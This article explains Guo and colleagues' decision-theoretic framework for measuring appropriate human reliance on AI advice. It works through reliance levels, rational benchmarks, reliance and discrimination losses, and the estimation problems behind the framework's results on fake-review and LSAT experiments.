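# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice: the decision-theoretic framework of Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman

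## Why judging reliance by outcomes can mislead

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a human makes the final choice. For example, software may suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, a risk score to a judge or a credit decision to a loan officer. Researchers use "reliance" to describe how people follow or override these recommendations, and much of their work since about 2020 has concerned how much reliance is appropriate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer one answer in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, using statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. They compare people who receive AI advice with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same cases. They developed this comparison because they think the usual way of judging reliance, checking afterwards whether the AI was right, misleads researchers.

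In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) showed 46 people the symptoms of fictitious patients and asked whether each had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. After answering, participants saw an AI tool's diagnosis and could keep or change their own. For example, a participant who had picked influenza and then saw "common cold" had to decide which diagnosis to trust.

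People usually argue for leaving this choice to a human because they hope for complementary performance, meaning that the human with AI advice scores better than either the human or the AI alone. This hope is reasonable, since people and AI systems make different mistakes and a person who could spot the AI's mistakes would outperform both.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Here g is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. When the AI was stronger than the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when the human was stronger, the combination did better than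 either alone (g = 0.46).

One team in Vaccaro and colleagues' pool of studies used the same interface and AI accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with advice 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI on it, but they did not test this.

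Most of those experiments involved older, non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, covering 420 papers by late October 2026. The results were similar: humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few of the experiments also measured the AI alone, and results vary a lot between experiments. Still, the two bodies of evidence are almost entirely separate, and both indicate that people who take AI advice tend to leave some of its value unused. To find out how that value is lost, researchers need a measure of good reliance.

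### The outcome-based definition

On the conventional view, reliance is appropriate when people follow correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers often measure the two separately, while some measure neither and just check whether people perform better with AI than alone.

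Researchers still judge reliance by outcomes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants were no better at overriding wrong advice (40.0% of the time without explanations, 37.7% with them), and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. More generally, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an intervention can improve decisions just by making people follow the AI more often.

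Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, worried about a different problem. Someone who "accepts" correct advice may have had the same answer in mind already, in which case nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI at all. So Schemmer and colleagues record the person's answer before the advice appears, and count only the cases where person and AI disagree. This gives two ratios:

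Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person held firm) ÷ (all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is the ideal. Schemmer and colleagues measured them in a study of 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. When the AI tool gave only its advice, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the tool also highlighted the words its advice was based on, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance changed little, to 69%.

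Von Felten and colleagues used the same ratios in their diagnosis experiment. With a tool trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, participants averaged 0.55 on relative AI reliance and 0.58 on relative self-reliance. With a tool trained mostly on dengue cases, they averaged 0.12 and 0.75. Both ratios are needed to see that people largely rejected the second tool's advice, including when it was right.

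By now the traditional measures and Schemmer's are about equally common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance. Ten take the traditional view, ten use Schemmer's ratios, and two take what the reviewers call the dominance view, which sorts the AI's influence on a person into beneficial and detrimental. The names differ, but in all of them the grade depends on whether the answers turned out to be correct. Here is how each view classifies the cases where person and AI disagree:

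| Person's first answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer's view | Dominance view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
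| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |

### Contradictory diagnoses and missing magnitudes

Guo and colleagues object that this way of grading can produce contradictory diagnoses. Suppose that in a yes/no task with 100 cases, the AI is right on 90 and the human alone on 70. With advice, the person follows the AI on 92 cases, 9 of which the AI had wrong, and overrides it on 8, 7 of which the AI had right. The person gets 83 cases right by following and 1 by overriding, for a final score of 84.

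This person could be diagnosed as relying on the AI either too little or too much. They would have scored 90 by accepting all of its advice, which suggests under-reliance. But 9 of their 16 errors came from accepting bad advice, so over-reliance is the bigger problem under the outcome-based definition. The diagnosis matters because a designer will try to increase trust in the AI to correct under-reliance, but reduce it to correct over-reliance.

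Schoeffer and colleagues' accounting helps show how one record can support both readings. On a yes/no task, the final score equals the AI's score plus the correct overrides minus the wrong ones, here 90 + 1 − 7 = 84. The nine AI errors that the person accepted don't appear in this sum, because the AI also makes them on its own. They count against the person only if the standard is to catch every AI error.

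Schemmer's ratios don't show whether anyone could have caught the AI's errors. If the human's errors and the AI's are independent, and the person overrides the AI only where their own first answer was different, the two disagree on 34 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right on 27 of those. The person switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 27 (relative AI reliance of 0.74) and keeps their own on only 1 of the other 7 (relative self-reliance of 0.14). Judged by these ratios, the person seems to defer far too easily. But if nothing visible distinguishes those 7 cases, the best policy is to accept the AI's answer on all 34, which scores 90 and lowers relative self-reliance to 0. If some visible feature distinguishes them, a person who used it perfectly would score 97, and the actual score of 84 looks much worse.

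Schemmer and colleagues were aware of this. They note that if an AI's errors are random, people should always follow either the human or the AI, whichever is better on average. They therefore limit their measure to tasks where a significant proportion of cases involve systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise. That restriction is fair, but you can't tell from the ratios alone whether a given task meets it.

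Guo and colleagues trace the confusion to two difficulties that the outcome-based definition does not distinguish. People may have a wrong idea of how often the AI is right, or they may fail to judge, from what they can see in a particular case, whether to follow it. Showing people how the AI did on test cases might correct a wrong idea of its accuracy. Poor judgement of individual cases might call for better incentives, a better display of the evidence, or an interface that makes people think before they accept. The framework measures the loss from each difficulty separately, so researchers can see which is larger.

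Guo and colleagues also object that a right/wrong measure ignores how far apart the person's and the AI's chances of being correct were. Suppose a person follows the AI in two cases, and the AI is wrong in both. In the first, the person's own answer had a 62% chance of being correct and the AI's had 60%. In the second, the chances were 95% and 55%. Both cases count equally as over-reliance, although following the AI lowered expected accuracy by 2 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second. Guo and colleagues therefore measure mistakes by the payoff that people lose through them.

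### Grading the strategy instead of the outcome

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already argued for a different standard. They call the conventional one "outcome-graded reliance", and one of their objections is that nobody can apply it until the result is known. Under this standard, seeing the best doctor in the world would count as inappropriate if the treatment failed. They also point out that identical choices can receive opposite grades. If two loan applicants have identical details and the AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults, then following the AI was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, even though no lender could have told them apart.

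Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately by accepting the AI's recommendation when the AI is expected to do better than the person would, and rejecting it otherwise. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, a person who is unsure should follow the AI, and that choice is still right on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

Complementary performance then depends on what information goes into the expectation. Track records alone can't produce it, because a person who has only those will follow the same party every time, but details of the case can. Experienced photographers, for example, trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snowy landscapes, where it often errs. The recommendation itself may also help. If an AI almost never gives a false positive, a person can accept its positive answers and scrutinize only the negative ones.

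Fok and Weld also show that outcome-graded reliance can be a poor measure of decision quality. In one example, an image task has 1,000 possible labels and the AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people check every answer. Working alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake 50%. With the AI, both accept its answer exactly when it is correct and otherwise work the problem out themselves. Both therefore have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery ends up 82% accurate and Blake 55%.

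One advantage of the outcome-based definition is that an experimenter can compute it from the answer key without estimating anyone's chances of being right. Where a person can verify the answer, as in a maze where the AI has drawn the path to the exit, the outcome-based and strategy-graded standards largely agree. They differ when chance affects the outcome, as when a judge predicts whether a defendant will be re-arrested. Fok and Weld also concede that strategy-graded reliance doesn't guarantee complementary performance, since people may misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's.

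To judge reliance precisely by a person's strategy, Guo and colleagues needed to calculate how well that person could have done with the information available. They took the method from their earlier research on charts. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo, Mamakos, Hartline and Hullman, 2023) compares people who read data visualisations with a rational agent who faces the same task and makes perfect use of what the chart shows.

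Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman give an example about salting a parking lot. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9% with equal frequency. An agent loses 100 points for leaving the lot unsalted on a freezing night and 10 for salting it on a night that stays above freezing. An agent who knows only the overall chance of freezing, about 8%, does best never to salt and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. An agent who can read the uncertainty from a chart salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses an average of 5.69. The chart therefore reduces the average loss by 2.27 points a night. A chart that shows only the average temperature doesn't reduce the loss, because the average is the same every night.

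These two scores give a scale for judging real people's decisions. Anyone who loses more than 7.96 points a night is doing worse than an agent who never looked at the chart. The scale also separates good decisions from lucky ones. On a night with a 15.9% chance of freezing, salting is the right decision, even though the salt is wasted about five times out of six. For AI advice, Guo and colleagues kept the rational agent and replaced the chart with the details of the case and the human's and AI's recommendations.

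## Reliance level, benchmarks and the two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues describe an AI-advised decision with the same five elements they had used for charts. Take a judge who has to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested:

- The state (θ) is the truth that the score depends on, here whether police re-arrest the defendant.
- The data-generating model is the joint probability distribution that produces the cases, their true outcomes and the recommendations.
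- The signal (v) is everything the judge can see when deciding: the details of the case (x), the human recommendation (yH) and the AI recommendation (yAI).
- The action (a) is the judge's final answer.
- The scoring rule S(a, θ) gives that answer a payoff, for example one point if it is correct.

The human recommendation is the answer the human would give without the AI. Usually the same person makes this recommendation and the final decision, but Guo and colleagues treat the two roles as separate. This lets them replace the original problem with a simpler "binary-adoption" task, in which the decision-maker only chooses between the human and the AI recommendation instead of predicting re-arrest. If y is the truth, choosing the human recommendation earns S(yH, y) and choosing the AI recommendation earns S(yAI, y).

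### The reliance level

Suppose there are 100 yes/no cases, with one point per correct answer. Human and AI agree on 60 cases, and their shared answer is right on 48 of those. They disagree on the other 40, which fall into two types that the judge can tell apart, say defendants with a long record (type A) and defendants with almost none (type B). The AI has an 80% chance of being right on each of the 30 type A cases, but only 30% on each of the 10 type B cases. Since these are yes/no questions, the human is right whenever the two disagree and the AI is wrong. The expected scores are:

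| Cases | Number | Human alone | AI alone | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 60 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Disagreement, type A | 30 | 6 | 24 | 24 (AI) |
| Disagreement, type B | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 (human) |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 75 | 79 |

The reliance level γ is the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that human and AI recommend different answers:

γ = Pr[a = yAI | yAI ≠ yH]

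Like Schemmer's ratios, γ leaves out the cases where the person's initial answer matches the AI's. A judge who ignored the AI would still end up with its answer on all 60 of those. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people who overrate their own competence, reports one measure that includes such cases and one that doesn't. Its "agreement fraction" divides the decisions that match the AI by all decisions, and would be 0.6 for this judge. Its "switch fraction" divides the switches to the AI's answer by the initial disagreements, and would be 0. γ is essentially the switch fraction, restated as a probability. It doesn't capture any effect the advice may have when it matches the person's own answer, such as making them more confident.

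### What an ideal decision-maker would score

The rational decision-maker knows the data-generating model, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected payoff. Without the signal, this agent can't tell one case from another and has to follow the same party every time. The resulting score is the rational baseline:

R∅ = max { E[S(yH, y)], E[S(yAI, y)] }

In the example R∅ is 75, the AI's score. An agent who sees the signal can choose afresh in each case, which gives the rational benchmark:

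R = E[ max { E[S(yH, y) | v], E[S(yAI, y) | v] } ]

Here the agent follows the AI on type A and the human on type B, so R is 79. The value of rational complementation, Δ = R − R∅, is the most that combining human and AI can add, which in this case is 4 points.

The appropriate reliance level γr is the rational decision-maker's reliance level, which is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. A person with a lower γ under-relies on the AI, and one with a higher γ over-relies on it. Defined this way, both terms describe a rate over many cases, so neither applies to a single wrong answer.

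The ideal agent still makes reliance errors under the outcome-based definition. The AI is wrong on 6 of the 30 type A cases where the agent follows it, and right on 3 of the 10 type B cases where the agent doesn't, for an expected total of 9 errors. Someone who knew the answers in advance could avoid all of them and score 88. But nothing the judge can see would identify those 9 cases, so Guo and colleagues measure people against the ideal agent's score of 79.

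### Splitting the shortfall

Behavioural performance B is the expected score of real participants' final answers. Suppose a person follows the AI on 20 type A cases and 8 type B cases, so their reliance level is 28/40 = 0.7. They score 48 on the agreed cases, 18 on type A and 3.8 on type B, so B is 69.8. This is 9.2 points below the benchmark and 5.2 points below what they would have scored by always following the AI.

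To find out how much of this comes from following the AI at the wrong rate, Guo and colleagues ask how well a rational decision-maker could do at the same rate. The answer is the mis-reliant rational benchmark:

Rm(γ) = the highest expected score among all strategies with reliance level γ

At 0.7, the agent follows the AI on 28 type A cases, and the human on the 2 other type A cases and all of type B. This scores 77.8. The two losses are then:

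Reliance loss = (R − Rm)/Δ = (79 − 77.8)/4 = 0.3

Discrimination loss = (Rm − B)/Δ = (77.8 − 69.8)/4 = 2.0

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the payoff lost by following it on the wrong cases. Both are in units of Δ, so this person lost twice as much by choosing the wrong cases as a perfect combination of human and AI could have added. The two losses always sum to (R − B)/Δ, and people achieve complementary performance when that sum is below 1.

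The same person seems to over-rely slightly under the outcome-based definition, since on average they accept 9.6 wrong recommendations and reject 8.6 correct ones. By Guo and colleagues' definition they under-rely slightly, and correcting their reliance rate alone would recover only 1.2 of the 9.2 points.

Here is how the measures treat several people who face the same 100 cases:

| Follows the AI on | γ | B | Rm | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
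| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 A, 0 B (ideal) | 0.75 | 79 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 A, 8 B | 0.70 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 A, 10 B | 0.75 | 69 | 79 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 30 A, 10 B (always) | 1 | 75 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 A, 0 B (never) | 0 | 61 | 61 | 4.5 | 0 |

The person who follows the AI on 20 type A and 10 type B cases has exactly the appropriate reliance level, yet scores lower than the person at 0.7, so having the right γ does not guarantee the best score.

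The person who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, but only because they never choose which cases to follow it on. They may be unable to tell type A from type B. If so, always following the AI is the best they can do, even though the framework attributes their whole shortfall to over-reliance. If a designer saw the reliance loss of 1 and persuaded them to follow the AI on only 75% of disagreements, and they picked those at random, their score would fall from 75 to 71.5. So a high reliance loss doesn't by itself mean that changing how often someone follows the AI will help.

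Dividing by Δ puts conditions on a common scale, but it also inflates the losses when combining the human and the AI can gain little. Suppose the AI's chance of being right on type B were 49% instead of 30%. Then R would be 77.1, R∅ would be 76.9, and Δ would be only 0.2. The person who follows the AI on 20 type A and 8 type B cases would lose about 5 points through poor discrimination instead of 8, but their discrimination loss would rise from 2.0 to 24.8. It therefore helps to look at the raw points as well.

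### How the best score depends on the rate

The mis-reliant benchmark is easiest to understand as a curve. Start with someone who always follows the human. Each time they switch to the AI on a disagreement, their expected score changes by the AI's advantage in that case:

d = E[S(yAI, y) | v] − E[S(yH, y) | v]

In the example d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for type A and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for type B. A rational agent who has to follow the AI on a fixed share of disagreements will use up that share where the advantage is largest. So rank the disagreements from largest to smallest advantage, and let d(q) be the advantage at position q, where 0 is the top of the ranking and 1 the bottom. Then, as an average score per case:

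Rm(γ) = E[S(yH, y)] + Pr(yAI ≠ yH) × ∫₀^γ d(q) dq

For 100 cases this gives a score of 61 + 24γ up to γ = 0.75, where it reaches 79. Beyond that point the agent has no type A cases left, and the score falls by 16 per unit of γ, reaching 75 at γ = 1.

The slope of the curve at any γ is the share of disagreements times d(γ). It is positive while the AI has an advantage on the next case and negative afterwards, so the curve peaks at the appropriate reliance level. If d is zero over a stretch, every γ in that stretch is equally good. The curve starts at the human's score and ends at the AI's, so the higher end is R∅, and Δ is the height of the peak above it.

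A straight line from the score for never following the AI to the score for always following it shows what people would score by following it at random. At γ = 0.7 that score is 70.8, a point more than the score of the person who followed the AI on 20 type A and 8 type B cases. That person did worse than random because they followed the AI on 80% of type B cases, where it was weak, and only 67% of type A cases, where it was strong.

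The curve also shows why Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoff rather than as distance from γr. In the example, the advantage drops abruptly from 0.6 to −0.4, so the peak is a sharp corner. Missing γr by 0.1 loses 2.4 points if γ is too low and 1.6 if it is too high. If the advantage instead fell evenly from 0.6 to −0.2 across the 40 disagreements, the appropriate level would still be 0.75, but missing it by 0.1 in either direction would lose only 0.16 points, because human and AI are almost equally likely to be right in the affected cases. In the extreme case Guo and colleagues give, neither recommendation contains any information about the truth. Every reliance level from 0 to 100% then does equally badly, so criticising anyone's rate would be pointless.

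Decision theorists have long known about flat peaks of this kind. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, remark that researchers had rediscovered them, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They studied experiments that pay people for accurate responses, and found that fairly large changes in a response, or in the cutoff behind it, hardly changed expected earnings. They concluded that payoffs are a weak way to instruct people. If the same holds for AI advice, participants paid per correct answer may have little reason to find the exact appropriate rate of reliance, and missing it may do little harm.

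*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an earlier attempt to relate accuracy to reliance, calculates the range of accuracy possible when people follow the AI on a given share of all cases. If the AI is right on 66.7% of cases and people follow it on 66.7%, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. To reach 100%, they would have to override the AI exactly when it was wrong. The ideal agent's benchmark, Rm(γ), gives a lower ceiling that depends on what people could have foreseen.

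### When people can beat the benchmark

Guo and colleagues state that R is an upper bound on the expected performance of any real participant. This is true of the binary-adoption task, but people in the original task may have other options. For example, with three possible diseases, a doctor who first thought of influenza might see the AI suggest a common cold and settle on dengue fever instead. If dengue is correct, the doctor earns a point that the ideal agent could not have earned.

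Even in a yes/no task, a person can sometimes improve the score by rejecting an answer that human and AI share. Suppose that on 10 of the 60 cases where the two agree, something visible showed that the shared answer had only a 30% chance of being right. Reversing the answer on those 10 would gain 4 points on average and raise the best possible score from 79 to 83.

The problem is worse when the answer is a number. Suppose the human estimates a 20% chance of re-arrest, the AI estimates 80%, and police re-arrest half of such defendants. Under a common scoring rule, 1 minus the squared error, either recommendation has an expected score of 0.66, while an answer of 50% has one of 0.75. Guo and colleagues concede that people are likely to give an answer of their own when recommendations are continuous, and leave extending the definition to future work.

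People may also know things that the researcher's recorded signal leaves out. A yes/no recommendation doesn't show how sure the person was. Suppose our judge felt certain on 5 of the 30 type A cases and was right on 4 of those 5. The judge could score 82 by keeping their own answer on these 5 cases and otherwise acting like the ideal agent.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest a test for such private information. They compare the ideal agent's score when it has only the AI's inputs with its score when it also has people's unaided decisions. If the second score is higher, people know something the inputs leave out, and it is the better ceiling. They also let the ideal agent take any available action instead of restricting it to two answers. But the test can only detect private information that affects people's unaided decisions, so it could miss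 how certain the judge felt.

### Explanations and the 2025 revision

In the 2024 version of the framework, the signal also included the AI's explanation of its recommendation, such as a list of the features that influenced it most. Guo and colleagues removed explanations from the signal when they revised the paper in September 2025. They reasoned that an explanation is a "garbling" of the case and the AI's answer. Software produces the explanation from those two things, so it can't add any information about the truth beyond what they already contain.

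Guo, Ustun and Hullman use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to prove that an ideal agent scores the same with or without the explanation. By the theorem, if you can produce one signal from another without looking at the truth, the original signal is at least as useful for every decision. Someone who has the case and the AI's answer can compute the explanation, and someone who has all three can discard the explanation. Each set of information is therefore at least as useful as the other, so the two are equally useful.

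By the same argument, an ideal agent who sees all of the AI's inputs and can give any answer doesn't need the AI's recommendation either. In the binary-adoption task the recommendation still matters, because it is one of only two answers the agent can give.

Explanations may still help real people because they can't extract all the information in a case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways this could happen. Some people perceive the evidence imprecisely, and may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the truth than to learn how the raw details do. Others form the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them check the AI's answer against their own understanding of the task. A person who knows nothing about how the details or the AI's answers relate to the truth can't make this check. They would need an explanation that gave the information directly,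 such as the probability that the AI is correct.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with giving no explanation, highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the review, so they must have changed how people behaved. They may have made people follow the AI more often, which would have raised accuracy because the AI was better at this task than they were. In an experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Those explanations contained little information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect.

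The 2025 revision also relaxed an assumption about the human recommendation. In the 2024 version, Guo and colleagues assumed that people make their own prediction before seeing the AI's and consult the AI before deciding. They wanted to exclude people who simply anchor on the AI's answer or never look at it, for whom reliance is hard to define. In the revised version, people only need to be able to form their own prediction and don't have to state it first, so the framework can cover experiments that show the case and the advice together. But researchers then have to estimate the human recommendation another way, for example from people who answered the same cases without AI, and they can't be sure which cases a particular participant would have disagreed with the AI on.

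## Estimating the losses, and what three experiments showed

Calculating the losses in the 100-case example required only the probability that the AI was right on each type of case. Researchers in a real experiment don't know this probability and have to estimate it from the data. Guo and colleagues explain how with an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants on their own, then judge the same 20 again with AI advice. Each of the 4,000 observations contains the defendant's profile, the person's first answer, the AI's recommendation, the final answer and whether police re-arrested the defendant.

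### From observations to benchmarks

Researchers can estimate behavioural performance B and the rational baseline R∅ simply by averaging the observed scores. The rational benchmark R is harder to estimate because it depends on how likely the human and the AI are to be right given everything visible in a case. If there were only a few kinds of case, researchers could estimate these probabilities by counting how often each was right on each kind. But a defendant's profile or a hotel review may appear only once in the data, which is too few times to estimate a probability. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two approximations of R, one too high and one too low.

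For the upper bound, they treat the observed data as the true distribution. If a profile appears once and the AI was right about it, their ideal agent assumes the AI is always right on that profile.

For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues use k-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into k groups of similar ones. The ideal agent sees only which group a case belongs to, and follows whichever of human and AI does better in that group. Ignoring the other details can only lower the agent's expected score. More groups preserve more detail, but each then contains fewer cases, so its averages depend more on chance. They choose k by cross-validation. They form the groups on one part of the data, compare the estimated payoff there with the payoff on the rest, and balance a higher payoff against a larger gap between the two.

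In the 100-case example, a single group would give the baseline of 75, and two groups that matched types A and B exactly would give the true benchmark of 79. But k-means groups cases by how similar they look, so it may miss the difference that matters for choosing between the human and the AI.

To calculate the mis-reliant benchmark Rm, Guo and colleagues rank each participant's cases separately. If a participant followed the AI on k disagreements, the ideal agent follows it on the k top-ranked cases. Because each participant's own reliance rate is kept, differences between participants add to the reliance loss. Suppose half the participants in the example always followed the AI and half never did. Their joint reliance level would be 0.5, which gives an Rm of 73, but their separate benchmarks of 75 and 61 average only 68.

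Guo and colleagues use the bootstrap to see how uncertain the results are. They repeatedly draw a random sample of the observations and redo all the calculations on it. The spread of the results indicates how much they depend on which observations the original sample contained. The bootstrap doesn't correct an upper bound that is too high, because the same flaw affects the bound calculated from every sample.

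### An ideal agent who knows the answers

Guo and colleagues base their main results on the upper bound. This is a serious weakness, because when every case is unique, the "rational" agent picks whichever answer proved right. In the 100-case example, the agent gets all 40 disagreements right, which raises R from 79 to 88. The upper bound therefore judges people by outcomes they couldn't foresee, which Guo and colleagues had themselves objected to.

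Consider the person who follows the AI on 70% of disagreements and scores 69.8. Held to the same rate, the upper-bound agent accepts the 27 correct AI answers plus one wrong one to make up the number, and scores 87. For comparison, suppose k-means separates the two types imperfectly, with 28 type A and 4 type B cases in one group and the other 2 type A and 6 type B cases in another. The same person's losses are then:

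| Basis of the estimate | R | Δ | Rm | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Share of lost points due to the wrong rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True probabilities | 79 | 4 | 77.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 13% |
| Upper bound | 88 | 13 | 87 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 5% |
| Imperfect groups | 76.2 | 1.2 | 74.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% |

The upper bound adds 9 points that nobody could have earned except by luck. All 9 go into the discrimination loss, so uncertainty is counted as poor discrimination. The upper bound also lowers the appropriate reliance level from 0.75 to 0.675, which is the share of disagreements on which the AI turned out to be right. The person, whose reliance level is 0.7, then seems to over-rely on the AI instead of under-relying.

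Guo and colleagues reply that they repeated the analysis with grouped cases and reached the same conclusions. This is reassuring, since grouping makes R too low instead of too high. But the check depends on the cross-validation, and they describe splitting the data at random. If many people answer the same question, that question will appear in both parts of the data, and an agent who has memorised its answer will do well on both. Later work by some of the same researchers estimates the probabilities with predictive models instead.

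### A problem in the printed procedure

The ideal agent behind Rm should use up its share only on disagreements, but the pseudocode Guo and colleagues printed for this step ranks all of the participant's cases, including those where human and AI agree. The AI has zero advantage on the cases where they agree, so these rank after type A and before type B.

Suppose one participant judges all 100 cases and always follows the AI, including on the 40 disagreements. The agent then follows the AI on the top 40 cases in the ranking, which are the 30 type A cases and 10 agreements. Following the AI on an agreement changes nothing, and the agent keeps the human's answer on type B, so Rm is 79. The participant therefore has a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 1, the reverse of what the definitions give. Over-reliance will never add to the reliance loss calculated this way unless the excess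 is larger than the number of agreements, but under-reliance is measured correctly.

The main text describes yet another procedure, in which the agent follows the AI on a share γ of all cases. At γ = 0.7, the agent could follow the AI on 70 cases, enough to cover every type A case, so the reliance loss would be 0 instead of 0.3. Ranking only the disagreements would fix both versions. Guo and colleagues' released code may already do this, so the printed steps don't prove their results wrong. But they are a reason to be careful with any finding that people over-rely on the AI and lose little by it.

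### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones that paid online workers had written. Their AI was right on 87% of the reviews. In each condition 80 people judged 20 reviews each, with a bonus for every correct answer:

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
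| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap of the words that mattered most to it | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that stronger forms of AI assistance made people more accurate. Guo and colleagues add that the experiment was badly suited to studying complementary performance, because the AI was so much better than the participants that Δ was small. An agent who chooses between human and AI can improve on the AI only where the AI is wrong and the human is right. If people were right on half of the 13% of reviews that the AI got wrong, even an agent who knew the answers would gain only 6.5 percentage points over the AI.

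Guo and colleagues also found similar reliance losses with the heatmap and the accuracy statement, but a lower discrimination loss with the statement. They suggest that the statement helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. This is puzzling, since it gave the same figure for every review. Lai and Tan did find that participants who saw the statement followed correct advice significantly more often than wrong advice, and they found no significant difference with the heatmap. But people hardly responded to the number itself. Even a false statement that the AI was 50% accurate led to better decisions than no statement, though that benefit largely disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant correct 5 out of 10 times.

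Participants also gave no first answer of their own, so Guo and colleagues substitute a random draw from the answers people give to that review on their own. This can make people seem to follow the AI when they don't. Suppose people working alone agree with the AI 60% of the time on every review, and one participant ignores it completely. When the substitute answer differs from the AI's, this participant's answer will still match the AI's 60% of the time, so their measured reliance level would be 0.6, although the true level is 0.

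### Law school admission questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people a better chance of complementary performance by pairing them with an AI about as accurate as they were. In one task, people answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI, an early language model called RoBERTa, answered 65% correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly. There were five groups of about 100 people each. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other three saw these plus short arguments for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two answers depending on its confidence.

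Every group with AI help did better than both the AI alone and people alone. People who had AI help without explanations were 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than unaided people, and explanations brought no significant further gain. Arguments for the AI's top answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct.

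Guo and colleagues found that participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain. For example, if unaided people were right on 60% of the questions, independently of the AI, then either the person or the AI, or both, would be right on 86%, which is 21 points more than the AI alone. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal agent in every condition, but their reliance loss was very small and their discrimination loss was large. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations that help people recognise the questions the AI gets wrong, rather than trying to correct their overall trust in it.

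The estimate behind this advice is not very reliable. The printed pseudocode would make over-reliance look harmless. Multiple-choice questions also produce disagreements in which the human and the AI are both wrong, so following one rather than the other loses nothing. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, so an agent who recognised a question from the data would know its answer, and splitting the observations at random wouldn't prevent this.

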